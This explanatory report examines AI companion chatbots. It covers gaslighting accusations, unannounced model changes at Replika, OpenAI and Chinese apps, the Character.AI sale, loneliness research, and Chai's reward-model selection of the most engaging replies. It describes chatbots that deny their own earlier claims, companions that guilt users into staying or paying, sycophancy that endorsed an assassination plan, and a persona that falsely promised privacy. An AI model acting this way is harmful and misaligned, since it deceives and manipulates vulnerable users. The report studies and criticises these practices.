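Intent may seem irrelevant to the person affected. If Sam ends up doubting his memory, the harm to him is the same whether the cause was deliberate manipulation or a badly written note. Some engineers already use "gaslighting" without regard to intent. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to a chatbot that makes a claim and later denies it, using a hypothetical workplace HR assistant as the example.

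If gaslighting doesn't require intent, far too much would count as gaslighting. A reader of Kirk-Giannini's online summary asked, "Does Nature gaslight us?" A mirage or a truthful optician can make you doubt your eyes without gaslighting you. The same problem arises for manipulation in general. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives the example of Daniel, who suddenly wants to get drunk and relive an old relationship because another person happens to trigger the desire. The desire bypasses his reason, yet the other person hasn't manipulated him. The philosophers who devised the example still think they can repair an account of manipulation that doesn't require intent.

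Kirk-Giannini's other conditions suggest how the definition of gaslighting might be revised to cover chatbots. The threat to self-trust must come from a claim that the hearer takes seriously, and the speaker must not know the claim to be true. The first condition excludes mirages, which claim nothing, and the second excludes honest opticians, who know their claims are true. If "intentionally communicates" were then replaced with something like "addresses to the user as a statement of fact", Bing Chat's false claim about the year would qualify, but a mirage still would not. This use of the word is coherent, but it is broader than any of the four accounts allows, and it drops the hostility that gives the accusation most of its force.

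The complaints are weak evidence that chatbots actually have this effect. The user who got Z instead of X wrote "You gotta be kidding me!", which is how people talk when they are sure of their own memory. Spear argues that gaslighting can no longer work once the target seriously doubts the gaslighter's credibility, and people who post that a chatbot is gaslighting them have usually reached that point. But they may have doubted themselves for weeks beforehand, and users whom a chatbot fully convinced would have nothing to post. An experiment could measure people's confidence in their memory before and after a chatbot falsely denied something it had told them.

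Chatbots can also weaken a person's hold on reality by agreeing with them. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) discusses a man who told his chatbot about his plan for an assassination and was assured that he was "well trained" and that the plan was viable. The paper calls such cases "distributed delusions", meaning false beliefs or memories that user and chatbot build up together. This may well be more dangerous than a false denial, but calling it gaslighting would be confusing, because it raises the user's confidence in his own judgement rather than undermining it.

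### Can the company gaslight its users?

Unlike chatbots, the people who run the companies form intentions, know how the memory works and decide what the persona may admit. They also hold most of the power in the relationship, so an account of gaslighting like Sweet's fits the company better than the companion.

The usual example is Replika. When the app stopped offering erotic role-play in 2023, its owner, Luka, said the app had never been intended for that. PC Gamer reported that users pointed to advertisements that had promised sexual relationships. To people who had subscribed because of those advertisements, Luka was in effect saying that they had misunderstood what they bought.

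Abramson would probably resist this use of the word. The Kirkus review of *On Gaslighting* quotes her view that gaslighting is "best understood as a form of interpersonal interaction" and not as a feature of social structures. Luka's statement also didn't attack anyone's sanity. It contradicted customers about a matter of public record, and they had the advertisements to prove they were right. If the statement was false, "misleading" describes it well enough. It could even have been true of the founders' original intentions and still have been a poor answer to people who had seen the marketing.

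Sweet applies the term more broadly. Her research found that institutions meant to help abused women could become part of the gaslighting, and her Scientific American article *How Gaslighting Manipulates Reality* endorses the idea of "structural gaslighting". Her example is watching a police officer murder George Floyd and then hearing that Floyd died of existing medical conditions. A companion company is unusual in that it can reach each user privately, through a character the user trusts, instead of addressing the public at large.

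A company could therefore meet even Abramson's stricter definition. It would have to know that its companions forget things and instruct them to blame the user's memory so that the user stopped complaining. No public evidence shows that any companion company has done this.

Companies demonstrably sell companions with limited memories, and some instruct them never to break character. This is less sinister than deliberate manipulation, but the companies are still responsible for it. A companion that could say "I don't have Monday's conversation any more" would spare Sam most of his distress, though it would also remind him that he was talking to software. A company that forbids its companion to say this has accepted that it will sometimes tell users their accurate memories are false.

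## What happens to users when a company changes their companion?

When a company changes or removes a companion, many users grieve as they might for a person. If the company says nothing, they also have to work out whether the change really happened. An announcement can settle that question, but users have still lost the companion they knew.

### How Replika changed in February 2023

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's owner, Luka, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. A later Garante decision says the regulator saw concrete risks to minors, partly because of the replies the app gave them. Luka had until 23 February to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million, according to *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users*.

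The order applied only to Italy, and it restricted the use of data, not sexual role-play. But within days, companions in other countries were also refusing erotic role-play, which had been part of the paid subscription. Luka issued no statement to prepare users. *'It's Hurting Like Hell'* reports that about a week later, the administrator of a Facebook group for Replika users said the company had confirmed that erotic role-play was "dead".

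Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had "married" his Replika, Lily Rose, in the app. In early February she began to rebuff him. "Lily Rose is a shell of her former self," he told Reuters, in a story Kitco republished. He sometimes saw glimpses of the old Lily Rose before she turned cold again, and he suspected further changes to the code. Luka may in fact have adjusted its filters several times that month. Some users said the filter also blocked affectionate conversation that wasn't erotic, according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*.

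Luka's reasons for the change are disputed. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that it had nothing to do with the Italian order or with investors, and that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a response to the order. The timing favours the paper's account, but both could be partly true.

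On 24 March, Kuyda announced that users who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the old version, an option newer users didn't get. She wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were" (Tong, *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*). Butterworth switched at three in the morning and was delighted, but he soon worried that Lily Rose would become "an obsolete model, forgotten by the developers".

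Users remained resentful after the reversal. In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 Reddit posts about Replika from 2023 and 2024, along with their comments. Users called the effect of an update "Post Update Blues", and some called themselves Luka's "test bunnies". One complained of "the gaslighting, blaming", and another wrote that anyone who wanted to be gaslit could talk to real people instead. The researchers altered quotations to protect users' privacy, so these may not be the exact words.

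### How researchers measured the loss

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. They split the posts at 3 February and used software to classify the sentiment and emotion of each one.

| Posts on Reddit | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
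| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental health terms, in total | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund, in total | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The negative share rose from about 25% to 38%. The researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023, so the February change very probably caused the rise.

Two of the researchers checked whether these posts expressed grief by reading 100 that the software had labelled as sad. Sixty-five explicitly expressed sadness, 60 connected it to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 said in some way that the companion was gone. This is good evidence that some users were mourning. But refunds came up five times as often as mental health, so many users were also reacting as dissatisfied customers.

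The team also asked 120 Replika users how they would feel if various things ceased to exist. Participants rated, out of 100, whether they would mourn the loss and whether life would have less meaning. Replika scored 64 on average, below a pet (75) but above a favourite game character (55) or brand (47). On separate questions about disappointment, Replika scored about the same as a favourite app or car. These users would therefore expect to miss a companion differently from other products. However, the survey recruited them from Replika's official online communities, which probably attract devoted users.

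De Freitas and colleagues think people mourn because of "identity discontinuity", the sense that a changed companion is no longer the same one. They tested this by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update after which the companion either behaved as before or turned cold and rejected attempts to spend time together. Half of the participants also read that they could go back to the original. The table shows how much participants expected to mourn, out of 100.

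| Imagined update | No option to go back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option reduced mourning for a cold companion, but people still mourned it far more than an unchanged one. The option also increased mourning among people whose companion hadn't changed. The researchers suspect it made these people wonder whether the update had altered something they couldn't see.

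Improvements can have a similar effect. Some of the 302 users in another experiment imagined an update that only made their companion better at understanding language. Their average score for identity discontinuity was 46, compared with 18 for no change. It reached 57 when the improved companion could also be in love with more than 600 other users.

People in these experiments imagined an update rather than losing a real companion. They also rated identity and mourning on the same page, so the results can't firmly establish that one causes the other. But the results help explain why customers can grieve when a company releases what it considers a better model.

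### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and simultaneously removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people had built companions on GPT-4o, which was known for warmth and for pleasing the user. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI restored it to paying customers within 24 hours of their protests. The company later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to adapt and preferred the way GPT-4o conversed.

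OpenAI later made a less visible change. On 2 September 2025, it wrote that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen another model. Later that month, users complained that emotional messages to GPT-4o were getting replies in a different voice. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the company was testing such a system. He wrote that it switched models for individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

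OpenAI had disclosed the plan in a blog post before it started. But someone who had missed the post could select GPT-4o, write about a bad day and get a reply from another model without a clear notice in the conversation. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes users who described a companion "trapped behind the Safety Layer" and a chat that kept "rerouting to the Safety model".

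OpenAI had a serious reason for the switch. A model that tends to agree with people is a poor choice for someone in a crisis, who may also be the least likely to choose a more cautious one. This justifies changing the model, but it is not a reason to leave the reply unlabeled.

OpenAI gave more warning the second time it removed GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that 0.1% could still have been several hundred thousand people.

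The model remained available through OpenAI's API, a service for software developers, so users with some technical skill could still run a companion on it. Everyone else had to use a newer model. O'Farrell's *Saving My AI Boyfriend* describes a "mass AI breakup" on the day before Valentine's Day, when ChatGPT stopped saying "I love you" and began to resist intimacy. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the company retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, so users who had settled on that model soon had to move again.

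### Why an unannounced change feels like gaslighting

Suppose the company behind Iris, Sam's invented companion, replaces her model overnight. Iris keeps her name, her face and the chat history. The new model receives the same system prompt and recent messages, but its replies are shorter and less warm. Sam asks what has changed. Nothing in the prompt or messages mentions an update, so the model is likely to have Iris say that she hasn't changed, and perhaps that Sam is reading too much into things.

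Sam is right, but Iris has told him he is wrong. Rereading their old messages helps him less than it did with the broken promise, because they can show what Iris said but not why her manner has changed. The company could easily settle the matter by telling him that it changed her.

The company's silence alone wouldn't meet most philosophers' definitions of gaslighting, since nobody there has told Sam he is imagining things. But the company is more clearly at fault than it is for an accidental memory lapse, because it knows about the change, can foresee that users will ask their companions about it, and has left the companions to make up an answer.

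Users can also believe a chatbot has been updated when it hasn't. Its replies vary by chance, and after one secret change, users may take any odd reply as a sign of another. Chang and colleagues grouped about 4% of their Reddit posts under dissatisfaction with updates, but a count of topics can't show how many of those complaints followed a real change. If companies announced their updates, users could more easily dismiss a mistaken suspicion.

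When a company changes a companion without announcing it, users ask each other whether they have noticed the same thing. Butterworth met a woman online who was also mourning her Replika, and he said they were "reassuring each other that we're not crazy". By contrast, people whose partners gaslight them often have no one who has seen the same thing.

Uncertainty can also keep people trying to repair the companion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 Reddit posts on endings and changes in companion relationships. Users who blamed the company often believed their real companion was still there behind the restrictions and looked for ways to rescue it. One user kept feeding saved conversations into a chatbot, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again". Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to move on more easily, although the paper's summary table lists repeated repair attempts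 as a common response in that group too.

### Companion shutdowns in China

In July 2026, two of China's largest AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, removed companions altogether by withdrawing a feature that let users build characters with fixed personalities. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June. New national rules on humanlike AI, due to take effect on 15 July, targeted services that offer sustained emotional interaction.

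According to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, Doubao announced on 3 July that its characters would go offline on 15 July and that users could see the related data until 15 October. Qwen announced on 4 July that it would disable humanlike and user-created characters on 10 July. Its users would also lose their settings and past conversations.

Doubao attributed the closure to "product function adjustments", while state media said the companies were complying with the rules. Doubao's users knew their companions were going, but the company told them almost nothing about why.

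Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. After she lost him, she cried for days and never got to say goodbye, according to Fu (2026) in *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said. Other users described an "emotional void," according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

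The rules aim to prevent emotional dependence, and they ban virtual romantic partners for minors. Abruptly ending a dependent relationship also causes distress, but that doesn't make the aim wrong. If a service is harming some of its users, keeping it open to spare them a painful ending could prolong the harm.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's bankruptcy could change who owns the companions even if the companions themselves stay the same. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which reproduces a court-approved document, notified users that the company was seeking to sell, license or dispose of "all or substantially all" of its assets. The court had approved the bidding procedure on 4 November.

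Ten days later, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a one-day-old firm, as the opening bidder for the app and its user data. Character.AI tried to keep the firm's backers secret. The judge made disclosure a condition of the bid, and the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

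Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that included $24.7 million in cash, as The News International (2026) reported under the headline *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*. A court hearing on the sale is due in December. The purchase covers the brand, the apps and the AI models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*). Disney will pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. User data will move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

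State attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. They say the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. They asked for nine conditions on the handling of user data, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft sale contract. The exclusion of under-18s answers part of the objection, but it can only protect minors whom the company has identified as under 18.

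A chatbot's own assurances can make the sale of users' data feel like a betrayal. When two consumer groups tested Character.AI, a persona posing as a therapist wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) takes this example from the attorneys general's court filing. The model had no control over the data, which the company was later free to offer to bidders, subject to the court.

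### What notice, labels, choice and exports can repair

Most of these companies offered users something, though often only after protests.

| Change | Warning | Reason given | What users could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's role-play, February 2023 | None | Safety and ethical standards | The old version, from 24 March, if they had joined before February |
| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | None | Move to GPT-5 | The old model, within a day, if they paid |
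| ChatGPT's rerouting, September 2025 | A general statement weeks earlier | Care for distressed users | Their chosen model for other messages |
| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | 15 days | Little use and better replacements | API access |
| Doubao's characters, July 2026 | 12 days | "Product function adjustments" | Old chats until 15 October |
| Qwen's characters, July 2026 | 6 days | New rules, according to state media | Neither settings nor chats |

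Advance notice gives people time to say goodbye and save what they want. Users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in September 2023, had about a week, and some organised digital funerals. They still grieved, and one described crying all night (Al-Sibai, in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*), but they knew what they were grieving for. Companies can't always give notice, because a company whose chatbot is sending sexual messages to children should stop it immediately. It can still explain the change the same day, which Luka failed to do.

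Version labels are the most direct answer to the charge of gaslighting. A line beside a reply saying that another model wrote it would confirm what the user had noticed. But labels interrupt the fiction, and a distressed user may learn from them that software has flagged them. Labels also need to cover more than the model's name, because a company can change the system prompt or the filter without changing the model. The experiment with the unchanged companion suggests that vague notices could worry users who had no concerns before, so labels should specify what has changed.

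Letting users choose between the old and new models repairs the most harm, at least for a while. It gave Butterworth Lily Rose back, and in the experiment it reduced expected mourning by about a quarter. But keeping old models running is expensive, and the company can withdraw the choice at any time. The choice can also defeat the purpose of a safety change if the people most at risk choose the old version. Luka compromised by restoring role-play for existing adult users but not for new ones, though this depended on knowing who was an adult.

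Users can export their chats to keep evidence and memories, and can give the text to another model to imitate. One user told a Reddit community that this had "partially" reincarnated a companion on Google's Gemini. But the company keeps the original model and system prompt, so the copy may be just close enough that the user keeps trying to perfect it.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose planned endings, in which the companion suggests closure and the app reviews what the user has learned about relationships. They haven't tested these designs with users. A farewell from the companion might have comforted Li. But if a company is closing a service for its own reasons, it should say so in its own name. Otherwise, it is using the character's affection to make a business decision easier to accept.

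## Do companion chatbots leave users better or worse off?

People usually feel less lonely just after talking to a companion chatbot. In trials lasting two to four weeks, however, using one hasn't reduced loneliness, and in the largest trial people became lonelier. Most researchers have tested whole chatbots rather than particular behaviours, so their results can't show how much of any harm comes from manipulation.

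### Relief after a conversation

Much of the evidence for a benefit comes from De Freitas, who later led the study of manipulative goodbyes. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) compared five ways of spending 15 minutes: talking to a companion chatbot, talking to a person, talking to a chatbot while believing it was a person, using YouTube, and doing nothing. Talking to the companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than using YouTube did. It also helped more than participants had expected.

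The team recruited 601 people but analysed only 296, because the other 305 failed a question about the order of the survey. Many of them seem to have found the question confusing, and including them didn't change the results. A more serious worry is that people who are asked how lonely they are both before and after a chat may guess the answer the researchers hope for. The team therefore ran another experiment that asked only afterwards, and again found a benefit.

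Another experiment, with about 1,100 people, lasted a week. De Freitas has described loneliness falling by around 15 points on a 100-point scale, which is a large effect. But the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes these as "momentary reductions", and Schoenberger reports that the researchers limit their claim to a day and a week. This matters because someone can feel better after every chat and still be just as lonely at the end of the month.

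The benefit seems to depend on feeling heard. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend?* reports that an empathetic companion reduced loneliness most, a plain assistant reduced it slightly, and a bot that could only do basic tasks didn't reduce it at all. The same warmth makes some users feel guilty about leaving, so a company can't easily remove it without also removing what helps them.

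App reviews are consistent with many users getting something they value from companion chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of 14,440 App Store reviews of Replika mentioned loneliness, and 89% of those were positive. But reviews can't show that the app caused an improvement, and lonely people may like such apps more.

### What happens over several weeks

In the largest trial, held in France in early 2026, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked about half of 12,365 adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, 2026). The rest carried on as usual. By the end, the first group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and lower in mood than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. Yet they rated their AI conversations as pleasant (Osmonbekov, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 2026).

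This is strong evidence that asking ordinary adults to confide in AI every day doesn't cure loneliness. It is weaker evidence about companion apps, because participants chose their own tool and many presumably used a general assistant. They were also following instructions, whereas most companion users seek out the conversation. A trial this large can also detect very small changes, so the typical participant may not have noticed any difference.

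The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, specifies that the researchers never see participants' conversations with the chatbots. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some chats might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out or call someone. That is plausible, but the trial can't test it.

In a University of British Columbia study, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks talking to a highly supportive chatbot, talking to a student they didn't know, or writing a short daily journal entry, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a fellow student, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot left students in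 a less negative mood than journaling did but didn't reduce their loneliness.

The chatbot even expressed more empathy than the students did. In De Freitas's 15-minute experiment, a chatbot and a person worked equally well, so the advantage of a human partner may take time to appear. A fellow student can become a friend, save you a seat or introduce you to someone. Students paired with a person were also the most likely to keep up the habit after the study ended.

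*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a smaller trial, had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot made no significant difference to users' social health or relationships. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They also saw more people in person during the break. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

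For 84.4% of these users, the most frequent use was productivity rather than company, and some asked other people for help when they didn't have ChatGPT. AI can therefore make people lonelier by replacing small requests that used to bring them together, even if it never flirts, pleads or pretends to be a friend.

### Months of use and relationships with people

Evidence about longer use is more mixed, and much of it is observational. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed adults in four Western countries for a year (2,149 people, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later scored higher on a single question about emotional isolation.

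In contrast, on a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. This measure is also more stable, so the link between heavy use and loneliness probably exists at least partly because lonely people turn to chatbots.

PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a longer controlled study in which the Replika group was less lonely and less socially anxious than the control group after one, three and five months. The comparison was fairly demanding because the control group had counselling services and health education events. The result makes it hard to claim that the benefits of a companion always fade within weeks, though people who know they are getting a new treatment may report feeling better because they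 expect to.

Studies of existing users look less encouraging. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that followed Replika users' Reddit posts over two years, interviewed users, and found comfort alongside more signs of distress. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that a Stanford analysis of more than 1,000 Character.AI users found poorer wellbeing among those who had few human contacts and used the service to make virtual friends. People with few friends may have had poorer wellbeing before they started using the app.

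Research on romance has the same problem. In the Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, a survey of 2,431 US adults aged 18 to 30, 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. The Institute for Family Studies' *Study Reveals AI Romantic Companions Impact on Young Adults' Relationships* (2026) reports that 69% of these regular users wanted to hide the extent of their use from their partner, and that frequent users tended to have less stable relationships and poorer communication. Secretly using a romantic chatbot could easily damage a relationship, but people in failing relationships also have more reason to start using one.

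In interviews, users have described both good and bad effects. Some of the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed became less interested in human romance, while others felt that the companion had taught them how to treat a partner. The review *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* says that research on romantic chatbots is still at an early stage and relies on observational data.

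An experiment described in PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* suggests that a chatbot can both help and harm the same person, which a single wellbeing score would not show. Chatbots with high emotional intelligence improved participants' psychological wellbeing but reduced their social wellbeing, and feeling close to the chatbot accounted for both changes.

### Dependence, harm and addiction

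Trials measure average effects, but they rarely show what dependence looks like in a conversation. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They left out histories that were only role-play. They defined emotional overreliance as reliance that grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy. Examples include struggling to stop a conversation and leaving important judgements to the chatbot.

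At least one behaviour linked to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the chat histories, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Visible harm appeared in 12 chat histories (10.5%), so most histories with such behaviour showed no sign of harm. The researchers recommend that companies respond to repeated and combined warning signs, such as dependence together with distress, rather than to a single message.

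Some users also showed less confidence in their own judgement. People who complain of gaslighting describe this kind of effect, although a user can lose confidence by deferring to an agreeable chatbot as well as by arguing with a stubborn one.

The 10.5% could be too high or too low as an estimate for users in general. A chat history can't show lost sleep or a neglected friend unless the user mentions it, and distress in a chat may have begun elsewhere. Among donors whose files had usable dates, half had a history spanning about two and a half hours or less, which is hardly long enough to become dependent. The analysis also excluded pure role-play, where a character is most likely to be jealous or threatening.

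The review of 12 studies that Dolan reported, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026, found that neither attachment nor addiction to companion chatbots had been established in the strict sense. In psychology, people are attached to a figure when they seek it out if frightened and feel distress when separated from it. Addiction usually involves losing control over a behaviour and continuing it despite harm.

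Some users describe something close to addiction. Earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues cite documented withdrawal, tolerance and relapse, along with disrupted sleep and schoolwork. These users are struggling, but researchers would need clinical assessments over time to tell a new disorder from loneliness, depression or a habit that someone dislikes.

### Why the results can all be true

The studies measured different things over different periods. Suppose Sam talks to a companion chatbot after a bad day and goes to bed feeling better. A researcher who questioned him that night would record a benefit. But if he used to phone his sister on such evenings and has stopped, he may be lonelier a month later.

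The comparison matters as well.

| What participants did | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to a companion chatbot | 15 minutes | Talking to a person | Similar relief from loneliness |
| Talked to a companion chatbot | 15 minutes | Using YouTube | More relief from loneliness |
| Talked to a supportive chatbot | 2 weeks | Talking to a fellow student | Loneliness fell only with the student |
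| Talked to a companion chatbot | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference in social health |
| Had personal conversations with AI | 4 weeks | Carrying on as usual | More loneliness |
| Gave up AI assistants | 2 weeks | Giving them up for one day | Less loneliness |

A new student surrounded by other new students has a better option than a chatbot, but a housebound person may not. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist, said such relief won't replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing".

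*The AI Amplifier Effect* draws on interviews with 30 people from a Chinese-language community who were in romances with AI, and argues that a companion "amplifies" whatever state the user is already in, for better or worse. That would explain why the same kind of product steadies one person and isolates another, but the idea is vague enough to fit almost any outcome.

A trial can show an average benefit even when some users end up much worse off. If 95 out of 100 users become 3 points less lonely and the other five become 20 points lonelier, average loneliness still falls by almost 2 points. Conversely, the French result could hide a group of people whom the conversations helped.

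Researchers need large samples and long studies to look for such groups. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* treats dependency and the displacement of human contact as documented in some groups of users, but not yet measured across the population. Lindahl (2026) explains in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that unhealthy attachments can also develop gradually and in private. The Carnegie Mellon team she describes is reading court documents partly because researchers have so little access to real conversations.

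On balance, a companion chatbot can probably comfort a lonely person for an evening, but daily AI conversations are a poor general treatment for loneliness. The evidence on people who have used a dedicated companion for months is too mixed to say whether the average user is better or worse off.

### Why wellbeing doesn't measure manipulation

A trial that compares using a companion with not using one measures the combined effect of everything about it, including its warmth, its availability, the time it takes up and any manipulation. Manipulated users could still end up happier if the companion comforted them enough, and users could end up lonelier just because they spent less time with other people. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, ChatGPT users became less lonely when they gave up the tool, which they used mostly for work, so even a clear harm from AI isn't evidence of manipulation.

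To isolate the effect of one behaviour, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rest of the chatbot the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues focused on sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, which reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including one study that lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI gave people immediate emotional support, but over time it made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. Sycophancy isn't always manipulative, but these studies are much closer to the evidence needed than a trial of chatbots in general.

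Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) developed a way to vary how strongly a chatbot acts as if it wants a relationship with the user, and used it in a four-week trial with 2,026 UK adults. They adjusted the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, to make it more or less likely to share personal details and express interest in the relationship. Participants can't easily undo this by giving the chatbot new instructions. Because the researchers could vary the strength of the adjustment, they could compare many levels, much as a drug trial compares doses.

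A similar trial could test the effects of the manipulative goodbyes. Half of an app's users would keep a companion that sometimes pleads with them to stay, and the other half would get the same companion with ordinary farewells. After several months, researchers could compare the two groups' loneliness, sleep, spending and contact with friends. De Freitas's experiments with Jessie measured only how long people stayed and how they felt about the reply.

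Even that trial would measure the harm manipulation does, not whether it happened. Suppose Iris tells Sam she will be all alone unless he buys the yearly subscription, and he pays because he feels guilty. He may enjoy the year and never regret the purchase, but the message still got him to pay by making him feel guilty.

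## Where does the manipulative behaviour come from?

If Iris tells Sam that she will be all alone unless he subscribes, there are at least four possible explanations. The company may have trained the model on replies that kept earlier users talking, or on replies that users rated highly. Someone may have instructed it to act needy. Or it may be imitating the many lovers in its training text who plead and sulk.

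Several of these causes can operate at once, and Sam would see the same message whichever was responsible. But the company needs to know the cause to fix the problem, because it can delete an instruction in minutes, while behaviour learned in training may persist even under new instructions.

### Training for engagement

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed public account of a companion company training for engagement. It describes how Chai Research, which runs the Chai app, used its customers' behaviour to decide what its chatbots wrote. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues considered engagement and entertainment the critical qualities of a social chatbot and wanted users to keep coming back.

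They started with GPT-J, a small language model by today's standards, and trained it further on novels and other literature. They then trained a second model, the reward model, to estimate how likely a user was to find a given reply in a conversation engaging. Nobody had to label the examples by hand. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging only if the user sent another message after it. Another version checked whether the user had pressed the button that requests a different reply.

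When a user wrote something, the chatbot generated several candidate replies, usually four, and the app showed only the one with the highest score:

shown reply = argmax R(r), for r in {r₁, r₂, …, r_N}

N is the number of candidates, and R(r) is the estimated probability that reply r is engaging, given the conversation so far. "Argmax" means the candidate with the largest R(r).

Suppose Sam says he is going to bed. The model generates four possible replies for Iris, and the app scores each by how likely it is to keep him chatting. "Sleep well" scores 0.15, "Good luck tomorrow" 0.20, "Night! Tell me how it goes" 0.30, and "Already? I was about to tell you something" 0.65. The app shows Sam the fourth and discards the other three, which were more likely to end the conversation. No one has instructed Iris to delay him, and the model that writes her lines has not changed.

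In a 30-day test, the researchers gave some new users the plain chatbot and others the same chatbot with one of three reward models. The table shows the changes relative to the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
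| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 100 of 1,000 users of the plain chatbot were still active on day 30, about 130 of 1,000 users would still be active with the best reward model. In shorter tests, a reward model trained on more data made conversations about 50% longer. (The abstract gives a figure of up to 70%, but the largest gain in the results is 54%, and part of that came from a better underlying chatbot.) Choosing from 16 candidate replies instead of four added about 14% but took four times as much computation.

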